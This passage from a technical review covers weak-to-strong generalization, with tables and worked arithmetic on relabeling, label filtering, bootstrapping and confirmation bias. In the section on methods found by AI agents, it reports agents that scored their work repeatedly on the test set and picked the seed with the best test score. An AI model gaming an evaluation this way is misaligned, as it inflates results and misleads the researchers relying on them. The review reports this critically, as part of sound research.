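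Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* by asking a different question, which is how a model should combine a noisy label with its own prediction before retraining. They study linear classifiers on two-class data with randomly flipped labels, and their procedure includes correction terms that stop an example's own label from influencing its prediction. When each class forms one cluster, the best retraining target is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the true answer is "yes" given both the label and the prediction. The target ranges from −1 (a firm "no") to 1 (a firm "yes").

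Suppose the student says "yes" with 80% confidence and the supervisor is 70% accurate. On a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), the best training target is 0.81 if the supervisor's label is "yes" and 0.26 if it is "no". Replacing every label with the student's answer would set the target to 1 in both cases. Discarding examples where the two disagree would set it to 1 in the first case and drop the second (a target of 0). Both shortcuts lose information. A practical version of the optimal rule did better than existing retraining methods when label noise was high.

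With a real supervisor, the student may have learned some of the supervisor's mistakes, so their errors aren't independent and the formula can be wrong. It is safer to measure p by checking a random sample of the disputed labels against ground truth. A sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to tell 67% from 50% but not 52% from 48%.

Unlabeled data can't replace this check. If the two models disagree on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, their answers look the same whether the student is right on 1,000 or on 500. Li and Cai prove a related result for linear students, using two possible truths that fit the same supervisor and student answers. Training on the supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one truth and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under the other. No method can reliably distinguish the two cases without correct labels, but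 a few can be enough.

### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure is the probability the model assigns to its answer. This works less well for long answers, where a model can express the same solution in many ways and spread its probability over all of them. A second measure is to sample several answers and count how many reach the same conclusion. The third is to train a classifier to predict whether an answer is correct, which requires some ground truth. (Ye and colleagues instead let the supervisor compare the old and new answers.)

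In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) compared several rules for choosing which weak labels to keep. Their own method is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on labeled questions from one dataset and used it on others. The method filters labels without replacing them, but both tasks require telling good labels from bad ones.

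The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice datasets. The supervisors were OLMo2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and each rule selected the same number of examples.

| Training examples | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Highest supervisor probability | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Highest probability, with five examples in the prompt | 77.9% | 86.5% |
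| Two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Highest classifier score | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Ground truth | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Choosing examples by the supervisor's raw probability was hardly better than choosing at random, and choosing them by the confidence it stated in words could be worse. On competition mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-4B, examples chosen by stated confidence gave 18.7% accuracy, compared with 19.6% for random examples and 22.0% for the classifier.

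The classifier's accuracy varied by task. On multiple-choice questions, its estimates were off by 3 points on average, and 98% of the labels it selected were correct. On the harder of two mathematics datasets, its estimates were off by 11 points on average, and only 69% of the labels it selected were correct. The classifier also did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles.

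### A classifier for what the student knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses a classifier to decide when the student's answer should replace the weak label. The classifier estimates P(IK), short for "the probability that I know the answer".

The student answers questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. Each question gets the label "I know" if the student was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. The researchers add a small output layer to the student and finetune the whole model to predict these labels from the question alone. Training the classifier therefore requires ground truth for ARC, but not for the task the supervisor labels.

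On the new task, the student's own answer becomes the label whenever P(IK) is above 0.8, whether or not the supervisor disagrees. On one science dataset, the classifier gave a P(IK) of 99.6% to a question about whether cancer results from an unregulated cell cycle, and 13.4% to one that offered "acid snow" as the name for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

The other questions keep their weak labels, with a small adjustment called graph smoothing. This assumes that similar questions usually have similar answers. The smoothed label for a question x is

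0.9 × (weak label of x) + 0.1 × Σⱼ aⱼ × (label of question j)

The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for questions whose internal representations in the student are more similar to that of x. Some of the labels in the sum come from the student, so its confident answers can influence the labels of questions it is unsure about. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 and the weighted average of the other labels is 0.9. The smoothed label is then 0.522, which changes the answer to "yes". Smoothing can't overturn a confident weak label, because it can change the answer only if the weak label was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

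The researchers tested the method with Qwen-14B as the student, using three sets of yes-or-no questions on science (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and common sense (CosmosQA). They compared the method with plain finetuning and with five alternative loss functions.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain finetuning | Best alternative loss | Selective method | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
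| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method scored highest in all six cases, beating plain finetuning by 2.5 to 5.4 points. It usually beat the best alternative loss by about one point, but by less than a tenth of a point on BoolQ with the stronger supervisor.

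### How much of the gain comes from selection

The selective method has an advantage over its rivals in that its student also trains on ground truth from ARC. Lang, Huang and Li include a useful control for this. They trained a student on the P(IK) task and on the weak labels together, but did not use P(IK) to replace any labels. These are the results with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor:

| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
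|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Smoothing only, no P(IK) | 89.9% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| P(IK) training, no labels replaced | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Labels replaced, no smoothing | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The control achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over plain finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ, and a little over one third on CosmosQA. Replacing labels added another 0.3 to 0.9 points, and smoothing added 0.3 to 0.7. So replacement seems to help, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

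The researchers also tested whether the classifier works on tasks without ground truth. They used AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random question the student gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1% | 89.3% |
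| CosmosQA | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The paper concludes that P(IK) generalizes to some extent across tasks and difficulties, which is true of the first three datasets, but on GSM8K the classifier was slightly worse than guessing. That is a problem for alignment because the hard tasks there are the ones without ground truth. AUROC also covers all questions, including those on which the models agree, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the student is right on most of the questions where they disagree.

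### Replacing only the labels the supervisor is unsure about

A method can also use the supervisor's confidence to find labels worth replacing. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* does this in two stages, mostly on math problems:

1. The supervisor solves each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If seven of the ten solutions agree, its confidence is 70%. The student trains only on problems above a chosen threshold.
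2. The finetuned student then solves the discarded problems, again several times each. Its confident answers go back into the training set with the labels kept from the first stage, and a fresh copy of the original student trains on the combined set.

The student replaces only labels that the supervisor gave with low confidence, so the method can't correct the supervisor's high-confidence mistakes. It is meant to recover the hard problems that filtering removes. On MATH, where problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, filtering at the strictest threshold lowered the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%.

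This loss can outweigh the benefit of cleaner labels. When Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on MATH, the student's accuracy rose from 27.2% without a filter to 34.4% with a threshold of 70%. It fell to 22.6%, below the supervisor's 23.8%, when the filter kept only the problems on which all ten solutions agreed.

The second stage raised the best results a little further:

| Student and test | All weak labels | Confident weak labels | With relabeled problems added | Ceiling |
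|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

Most of the improvement came from filtering, before the student relabeled anything. In four comparisons on GSM8K with Llama 3, adding only the student's confident answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Adding all of its answers never helped and lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points.

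These figures use the thresholds that gave the best test accuracy, which can't be identified without ground truth. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding the second stage improved on the first stage alone at all 16 combinations of thresholds. On MATH, it did so at only 4 of 15, contrary to the paper's claim that the second stage helps at every threshold. The best first-stage threshold ranged from 30% for DeepSeek to 70% for Llama 3, both on MATH. The researchers leave open how to choose it automatically.

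The gains were smaller on yes-or-no tasks, where the method measured confidence by the probability of the answer instead of by repeated samples. On SciQ, with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.7%. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best result for Qwen-14B was 92.95%, compared with 92.60% for plain finetuning. With a threshold of 90%, Qwen-7B scored half a point lower than it did with plain finetuning. The researchers suspect that the different confidence measure is part of the reason for the smaller gains.

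### Keeping only the labels on which both agree

Consensus-based retraining instead discards disputed labels. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) compared it with full retraining, in which the model's answers replace all the labels. In most of their experiments, they scrambled the labels at random, as companies might do to protect people's privacy. There was no weak supervisor, and they trained the same kind of model before and after relabeling.

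The table shows results for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100.

| | CIFAR-10, heavy noise | CIFAR-100, heavy noise | CIFAR-100, lighter noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of given labels | 32.6% | 22.4% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy of model's labels | 59.3% | 24.9% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy of labels where both agree | 76.2% | 76.1% | 94.8% |
| Share of examples where both agree | 31% | 11% | 56% |
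| Test accuracy before retraining | 57.8% | 23.5% | 55.8% |
| Test accuracy, full retraining | 60.1% | 24.4% | 57.0% |
| Test accuracy, consensus | 63.8% | 30.0% | 59.5% |

Consensus did best in all three cases, even when it used only 11% of the data. The last column also shows a limit of the replacement arithmetic, because full retraining made the labels slightly less accurate, yet test accuracy rose by more than a point.

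Consensus also beat a confidence rule that kept the half of the data on which the model was most confident. On CIFAR-100 with heavy noise, the confidence rule reached only 25.0%. Keeping half the data put the rule at a disadvantage, because the model was right on about 25% of the examples, so at most half of the labels it kept could be correct. A stricter threshold might have done better.

Agreement is strong evidence that a label is correct here because the noise is random. With 100 classes, a randomly chosen wrong label will rarely match the model's answer unless the model has memorized it. The advantage was smaller with human labeling mistakes. On a version of CIFAR-100 labeled by people, test accuracy was 55.5% before retraining, 56.9% with full retraining and 57.7% with consensus.

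A weak supervisor and its student share many mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. In the earlier table of 100 questions, they agreed on 80 and were both right on 55, so a consensus set would be 69% correct. Using the student's answers for all 100 questions would give 70%. The consensus set would also leave out the 15 questions on which the student could have corrected the supervisor.

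### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, retrain a student on the examples where it is most confident, but keep the supervisor's labels instead of using the student's answers. They study image tasks with misleading patterns. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a model can learn to classify the bird by its background.

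Although the weak labels stay in place, the loss function gives less influence to those the student finds unlikely. If the student assigns probability s to the weak label, the loss is

(1 − s^k) / k

for a constant k between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies the example's pull on the student by s^k. With k = 0.5, a weak label to which the student gives a probability of 4% pulls only a fifth as hard. The student can therefore partly ignore a label it confidently rejects, but the label never starts to pull toward the student's answer.

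The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons between pairs of models. On Waterbirds, the average relative improvement was 7% overall and 21% for the group of images on which the model did worst.

Part of the benefit came from making the student's training data more like the supervisor's. Problems arise when unusual combinations, such as a waterbird on land, are more common in one dataset than in the other. When they were rare in the supervisor's data and common in the student's, selecting by confidence removed a larger share of them than of other images. In that setting on Waterbirds, retraining on the confident subset gave 4.8 points more than retraining on all the data. Like the filter on math problems, the selection made the training set less varied, but here that helped because the supervisor had seen few of the unusual combinations and labeled them less reliably.

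## Repeating the relabeling without an outside check

If a student corrects more labels than it spoils, the next student gets a cleaner training set. But a second round of relabeling lacks the first round's advantage of a student stronger than the model that labeled the data. The new student learns from a copy of itself, so it can improve on the labels only by failing to learn some of its predecessor's mistakes.

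Most experiments in this section don't check the labels against ground truth or new judgments from the supervisor between rounds. Some filter the labels or bring in a larger model instead.

### Two rounds with the same model

EleutherAI calls its version strong-to-strong training. The student, Llama 3 8B, has 8 billion parameters, and the supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, has 0.5 billion. The team measured performance on the 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, using AUROC, which here measures how well a model separates "yes" examples from "no" examples.

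Llama 3 trained on the weak labels for up to three passes, then predicted an answer for every example it had trained on. The team replaced all the weak labels with these predictions, trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 on them, and then relabeled and retrained once more.

The team reasoned that a fresh copy would do no worse than the first student even if it imitated the new labels perfectly, and that it might pick up fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But two rounds did not consistently improve on the first student.

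The team's guarantee covers only copies that imitate their labels perfectly, and imperfect imitation can add new mistakes. The student had also been trained on the weak label of every example it relabeled, so some of its new labels may have repeated the old ones.

### Relabeling on top of a confidence loss

EleutherAI's students did not start from plain finetuning. Unless an experiment tested another loss, the team trained them with an auxiliary confidence loss. In its simplest form, this changes the training target for each example to

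(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current hard answer

The team set α to 0.5. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently answers "yes", the target is 0.65. So the loss was already pulling the student toward its own answers before any relabeling.

The experiment therefore compared the confidence loss plus relabeling with the confidence loss alone. It did not measure what relabeling adds to plain finetuning, where the student may copy more mistakes and leave more for a second round to correct. But EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the loss helps models of this size, so relabeling might have done no better without it.

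### Relabeling with probes

The team also tried relabeling with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe is too simple to learn many of the supervisor's odd mistakes, so its answers should depend more on distinctions the pretrained model already makes.

The team trained two kinds of probe to predict the weak labels from the middle-layer activations of the pretrained Llama 3. One was logistic regression, and the other used the labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. The team then used each probe to relabel its own training set and trained Llama 3 on the new labels.

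Both versions did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets, though they occasionally did better. Changing the layer, the number of neighbors or the regularization strength gave no clearly better results. Dropping the 10% of labels that a probe most strongly contradicted also gave poor results.

The neighbor method seems to have failed because the probes were not accurate enough. They also did poorly when the team used them directly as classifiers. Copying the old labels can't explain the failure, because even if an example counts as one of its own 50 neighbors, its weak label makes up only 2% of the new label.

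EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything Llama 3 knows about these tasks. If so, no relabeling scheme that relies on the student's knowledge could add much. The team cautions that larger models might behave differently.

### A second student that was worse than the first

In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) found that another round can do harm. They trained each student on eight datasets at once, covering skills such as math word problems, fact-checking, reasoning about time and planning a robot's actions. The models came from the Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5B supervising 1.8B, 1.8B supervising 4B, and 4B supervising 7B.

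After training, each student relabeled its own training data. Zhou and colleagues sorted the examples into five groups:

- both models right
- only the student right
- only the supervisor right
- both wrong, with the same answer
- both wrong, with different answers

The student and the weak model gave the same answer on most examples. When only one was right, it was more often the student, so the student's labels were more accurate than the weak labels they replaced.

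The researchers then trained a second version of the strong model on the first student's labels and compared the two students. This time, when only one of the two was right, it was more often the first, so the second student was less accurate even though it had trained on better labels.

A comparison of training sets gave the same result. Students trained on the supervisor's labels did best, followed by those trained on a mixture of the supervisor's and the student's labels, then those trained on the student's labels alone.

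Label accuracy alone can't predict this loss. It also couldn't predict the gain from slightly less accurate labels in Das and colleagues' image experiments. Accuracy did matter among labels from the same source, since Zhou and colleagues got their best results from weak labels after removing all the wrong ones, which requires ground truth.

The researchers attribute the second student's decline to overconfidence and a lack of variety in its answers. Their evidence for overconfidence includes examples that the student got wrong and its supervisor got right. Those mistakes alone don't prove overconfidence, because a model can be wrong without being confident.

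### Using the student's answers to train a filter

Since the supervisor's labels made better training data, Zhou and colleagues kept them and used the student only to help choose among them. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the answers on which the student and supervisor agree, and treat them as good examples.
2. Collect the student's answers where the two disagree, and treat them as bad examples.
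3. Train a reward model, which starts as a copy of the strong model, to tell the two sets apart.
4. Apply the reward model to the weak labels and keep the ones it accepts.

The reward model learns a score R that maximizes

average R on agreed answers − average R on the student's disputed answers

The strong model then trains first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. The whole procedure uses no ground truth beyond what trained the supervisor.

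With the 0.5B supervisor, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from about 0.3 to about 0.5. The selected labels were more accurate than either the full set of weak labels or the student's own labels. Skipping the first training stage made the result worse for all three pairs of models.

The method helped less as the supervisor improved, and the 7B student did about as well without it. In a later test with supervisors of up to 32B and students of up to 72B, the method still beat plain weak-to-strong training at every size, with performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.3.

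The choice of bad examples is odd, because the student was right more often than the supervisor when they disagreed. In the earlier table of 100 questions, 69% of the agreed answers are right, compared with 75% of the student's answers where the two disagreed. A reward model trained on that data would learn to score the agreed answers higher, even though they are less accurate.

Zhou and colleagues assume that both models are more accurate where they agree than they are overall. This assumption is more plausible for tasks with many possible answers, such as math word problems, than for yes-or-no questions, where two models that are both wrong always agree.

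### Bringing in a larger model each round

A second round may help more if it uses a more capable model. OpenAI tested this in its original weak-to-strong experiments under the name bootstrapping. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. OpenAI used two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student.

Bootstrapping is useful when a student learns well from a supervisor close to its own size but badly from a much smaller one. Suppose a small model scores 30%, and the ceilings are 50% for a medium model and 70% for a large one. If the small model supervises the large one directly with a PGR of 0.1, the large model reaches 34%. If each smaller step has a PGR of 0.4, the medium model reaches 38% and the large one then reaches about 51%. But if direct supervision had a PGR of 0.5, the large model would reach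 50% without the medium model, and the extra step would add only about one percentage point.

OpenAI's results fit this reasoning. In chess, PGR fell as the gap between the models grew, and bootstrapping raised it, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as students got larger when the intermediate steps were included, but leveled off without them.

On the language tasks and in reward modeling, a larger gap did not lower PGR in this way. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modeling.

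*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a case where intermediate steps made the results slightly worse. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to them. The researchers trained a 0.5B model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and then distilled it into larger models, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models.

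| Final student | Best score through a chain | Best score directly from the 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| 7B | 70.0–71.3% | 72.7% |
| 14B | 76.8% | 77.7% |

Longer chains of models performed slightly worse than shorter ones, possibly because each model passes on only part of what the first one learned. Training the larger model directly with reinforcement learning worked better than every version with a weak teacher.

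### Filtering the labels between generations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used their label-filtering classifier in a chain of models, where each trained student supervises the next, larger model. Before each student trains, the classifier selects the most reliable labels from that student's supervisor.

They tested this on chess puzzles, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. The table gives the share of test puzzles each student solved.

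| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered labels from the 0.6B model | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels from the 0.6B model | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Ground truth, same number of puzzles | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

Without a filter, the chain added 3.1 points for the 4B student but only 1.0 for the 14B student. With the filter, the gain grew from 1.5 points to 4.1. The filtered chain also beat the 46.1% reached by a single filtered step from the 8B model to the 14B model.

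This chain has an outside check, because the classifier learns from chess puzzles with known solutions. Those puzzles come from the same collection as the ones it later filters. The first supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels that the filter kept were correct. It would be hard to select labels that well without ground truth.

The filter also helped when the student was the same size as its supervisor. A 0.6B student trained on labels from the 0.6B supervisor solved 10.6% of the puzzles without the filter and 15.5% with it.

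Filtered weak labels beat ground truth mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. The 14B student scored 44.1% when trained on the supervisor's moves for those puzzles, 43.6% when trained on the official solutions to the same puzzles, and about 40% when trained on official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles.

The filter favored easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the result for large students. The 14B student scored only 35.9% when trained on a random selection with the same mix of difficulty and no filtering for correctness. Some of the chain's gain may therefore come from choosing more useful training examples at each step, in addition to removing wrong labels.

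### Four rounds of speech recognition

In *GigaSpeech 3*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) report steady gains from repeated relabeling without new ground truth. They built speech recognizers for five Arabic dialects, using about 60 hours of human transcripts for each dialect and thousands of hours of untranscribed web audio.

For each dialect, the team pretrained a model on the audio and finetuned it on the human transcripts. They used this labeling model to transcribe the web audio, then trained a new recognizer from scratch on those transcripts. This differs from weak-to-strong generalization because the new recognizer had no pretrained knowledge it could use to correct the labels.

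For Saudi and Syrian Arabic, the team then ran four rounds of noisy-student training, a kind of self-training in which the student usually learns from distorted inputs. In each round, they filtered the current audio-text pairs, trained the next recognizer on those that remained, and generated new transcripts.

The initial transcripts were filtered by recording length, recognition score, duplication and text quality. The recognition score is the model's own measure of confidence, but the other criteria can catch faulty pairs of recordings and transcripts even when the model is confident.

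The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

| | Saudi | Syrian |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling model | 12.98% | 15.11% |
| First recognizer trained on its transcripts | 13.13% | 14.95% |
| After two rounds | 12.42% | 14.51% |
| After four rounds | 12.12% | 14.25% |

The error rate fell in every round, by a total of 7.7% of its starting value for Saudi and 4.7% for Syrian over the four rounds. The first Saudi recognizer was slightly worse than the model that had labeled its data, but repeating the relabeling produced one that was better than that model.

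After filtering, the final sets contained only 22% of the untranscribed Saudi audio and 29% of the Syrian, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three dialects, which went through a single selection. Each round included both filtering and relabeling, so the experiment can't show how much either one contributed.

Good starting labels may also have been necessary. The team used repeated rounds only for these two dialects because the method assumes a fairly accurate labeling model. The labeling models for the other dialects had error rates between 31% and 38%.

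Repeated relabeling may work better for speech than for yes-or-no questions. A wrong "yes" looks the same as a right one, but a transcript with a few wrong words still contains plenty of correct information, and a badly wrong transcript may be recognizable by its unusual length or repeated text.

### Methods found by AI agents

In the study by Wen and colleagues, some of the methods that AI agents developed also replace weak labels with the student's predictions. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

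One method, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It combines the weak label with the student's opinion instead of discarding either:

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, using several prompts and both orders of the responses.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two agree.
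3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the student's preference into a new soft label.
4. Train the student on the new labels.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, recompute the labels and retrain. The method runs two such rounds.

Suppose the untrained student gives response A a probability of 80%, the supervisor chooses B, and the supervisor seems to be right 70% of the time on examples like this one. The new label gives A a probability of

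(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

If the supervisor seems no better than chance, the new label stays at the student's 80%. In its rounds of relabeling, EleutherAI discarded the weak labels after training the first student. EM Posterior uses the weak labels again in every round, so they can still help correct the student's mistakes.

The other method, Epiplexity, reached 0.62 with a single relabeling. As in iterative label refinement, two students each label the half of the data they did not train on. The method then trains another copy on these labels and records how much the loss on each example falls. It treats a small fall as a sign of noise, so it takes the 40% of examples whose loss fell least and moves their labels toward 50%. But an easy example can also show a small fall, because its loss was low to begin with.

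Both results are well above the 0.23 that human researchers reached with earlier methods, but they depended on outside information. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time. Wen and colleagues note that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

In an extreme case, an agent trained many students that differed only in their random seed, picked the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Selecting by test score made the repeated relabeling a search guided by ground truth, which an actual weak supervisor would not have.

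It is also unclear how well EM Posterior and Epiplexity transfer to other tasks. Anthropic's figures on mathematics and code are for the agents' best method, which is neither of these. A second method, which neither account names, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues say it relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code.

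The EM Posterior method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first might work better.

### Comparing the repeated procedures

The table also includes single relabelings relevant to the comparison. It omits the unchecked variant of iterative label refinement, which Ye and colleagues compared with their supervised version.

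| Experiment | Who relabels | What changes between rounds | Outside information after the first weak labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, strong-to-strong | The student, on its own training data | All labels; fresh copy of the same model | None | No consistent gain in two rounds |
| EleutherAI, probes | A simple classifier on the student's activations | All labels, once | None | Worse on many datasets |
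| Zhou and colleagues, second student | The student, on its own training data | All labels, once | None | Less accurate than the first student |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model | No one; the student helps filter weak labels | Smaller training set in the second stage | None | PGR from about 0.3 to 0.5 with the 0.5B supervisor |
| OpenAI, bootstrapping | Each student, for the next | Larger model | Pretraining of the larger models | Gains in chess, small gains on language tasks, none in reward modeling |
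| *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* | Each student scores the next one's answers | Larger model | Pretraining of the larger models | About one point worse than direct transfer |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, unfiltered chain | Each student, for the next | Larger model | Pretraining of the larger models | 39.1%, against 38.1% in one step |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, filtered chain | Each student, for the next | Larger model and newly filtered labels | Pretraining of the larger models; ground truth for the filter | 48.2%, against 44.1% in one step |
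| Liu and colleagues, *GigaSpeech 3* | Each recognizer, for the next | New transcripts and stricter selection | Filtering rules for audio and text | Word error from 13.13% to 12.12% and from 14.95% to 14.25% |
| Wen and colleagues, EM Posterior | The student, combined with the weak label | New soft labels and error estimates | Test scores while agents developed the method | PGR of 0.78 on chat; no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |
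| Wen and colleagues, Epiplexity | Two students, each on the half it did not train on | All labels, once | Test scores while agents developed the method | PGR of 0.62 on chat |

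## How errors become self-confirming over rounds

Repeated relabeling can make labels worse through confirmation bias or drift. In confirmation bias, the student trains on a wrong answer and becomes more confident in it. In drift, the label set as a whole moves toward the answers the student's prior favors, whether or not the supervisor intended those answers. Drift can happen without rising confidence, and it can replace correct labels as easily as wrong ones.

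### Wrong answers that become training targets

Suppose the right answer is "no", but the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If its answer becomes a hard label, the target for "yes" is 1. With cross-entropy loss, the push on the student's log-odds for "yes" is proportional to the target minus the current probability, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The push weakens as the probability rises, but it never reverses. A soft label of 0.6 would give a push of zero, so the error would persist but not grow.

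Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied the problem in image classification in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They gave a network a few correctly labeled images and had it label the rest. After each pass through the data, its latest predictions became the labels for the next pass. The labels were soft, but the loss included a term that rewarded putting most of the probability on one class, so they could still harden.

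To track the bias, the researchers averaged −log(probability) over all the classes for every image the network misclassified. With ten classes, this score is 2.30 when the network gives them equal probability. It is about 4.15 when the network gives one wrong class 91% and each of the others 1%. During training, the network became much more confident in its wrong answers.

The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

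| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own labels, no safeguards | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Mixup and at least 16 true labels per batch | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes the network less confident. The other safeguard shows the network true labels more often. There are only 500 true labels, so a batch of 100 images would otherwise contain about one.

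Rewarding certainty too strongly undid much of the benefit. With 500 true labels and both safeguards, giving the certainty term five times as much weight raised the error from 13.7% to 25.9%. The loss also had a term that discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class. Weakening that term as well raised the error to 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

Early mistakes seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the model's labels at the end of training. The bias was worse with fewer true labels, and extra labels helped more when added early.

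A strong student trained only on weak labels has no true labels to put in each batch. It can still use mixup, but mixup can only reduce its confidence in a wrong answer, without identifying which answers are wrong.

### How repeated relabeling favors some patterns

Kernel ridge regression is a method for predicting numbers, and it shows exactly how labels drift. A kernel is a formula for the similarity between two examples. Let G be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and y the list of labels. The model's predictions are Ga, where training chooses the weights a to minimize

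‖y − Ga‖² + λ aᵀGa

The first term is the mismatch with the labels, and the second is a penalty on complicated functions. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (G + λI)⁻¹y, so the predictions are

ŷ = G(G + λI)⁻¹y

Any set of labels is a sum of patterns called the eigenvectors of G. Each pattern has an eigenvalue d, which is larger for patterns that fit the kernel's idea of similarity. Multiplying a pattern by G multiplies it by d, so training multiplies it by d/(d + λ). If the predictions replace all the labels and the model trains again with the same λ, the factor applies again. After k rounds it is

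(d / (d + λ))ᵏ

With λ = 1, a strong pattern with d = 9 and a weak one with d = 1 shrink at very different rates:

| Rounds | Strong pattern left | Weak pattern left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The kernel acts as the student's prior. Both patterns shrink, so the predictions get less extreme, but the weak pattern almost disappears.

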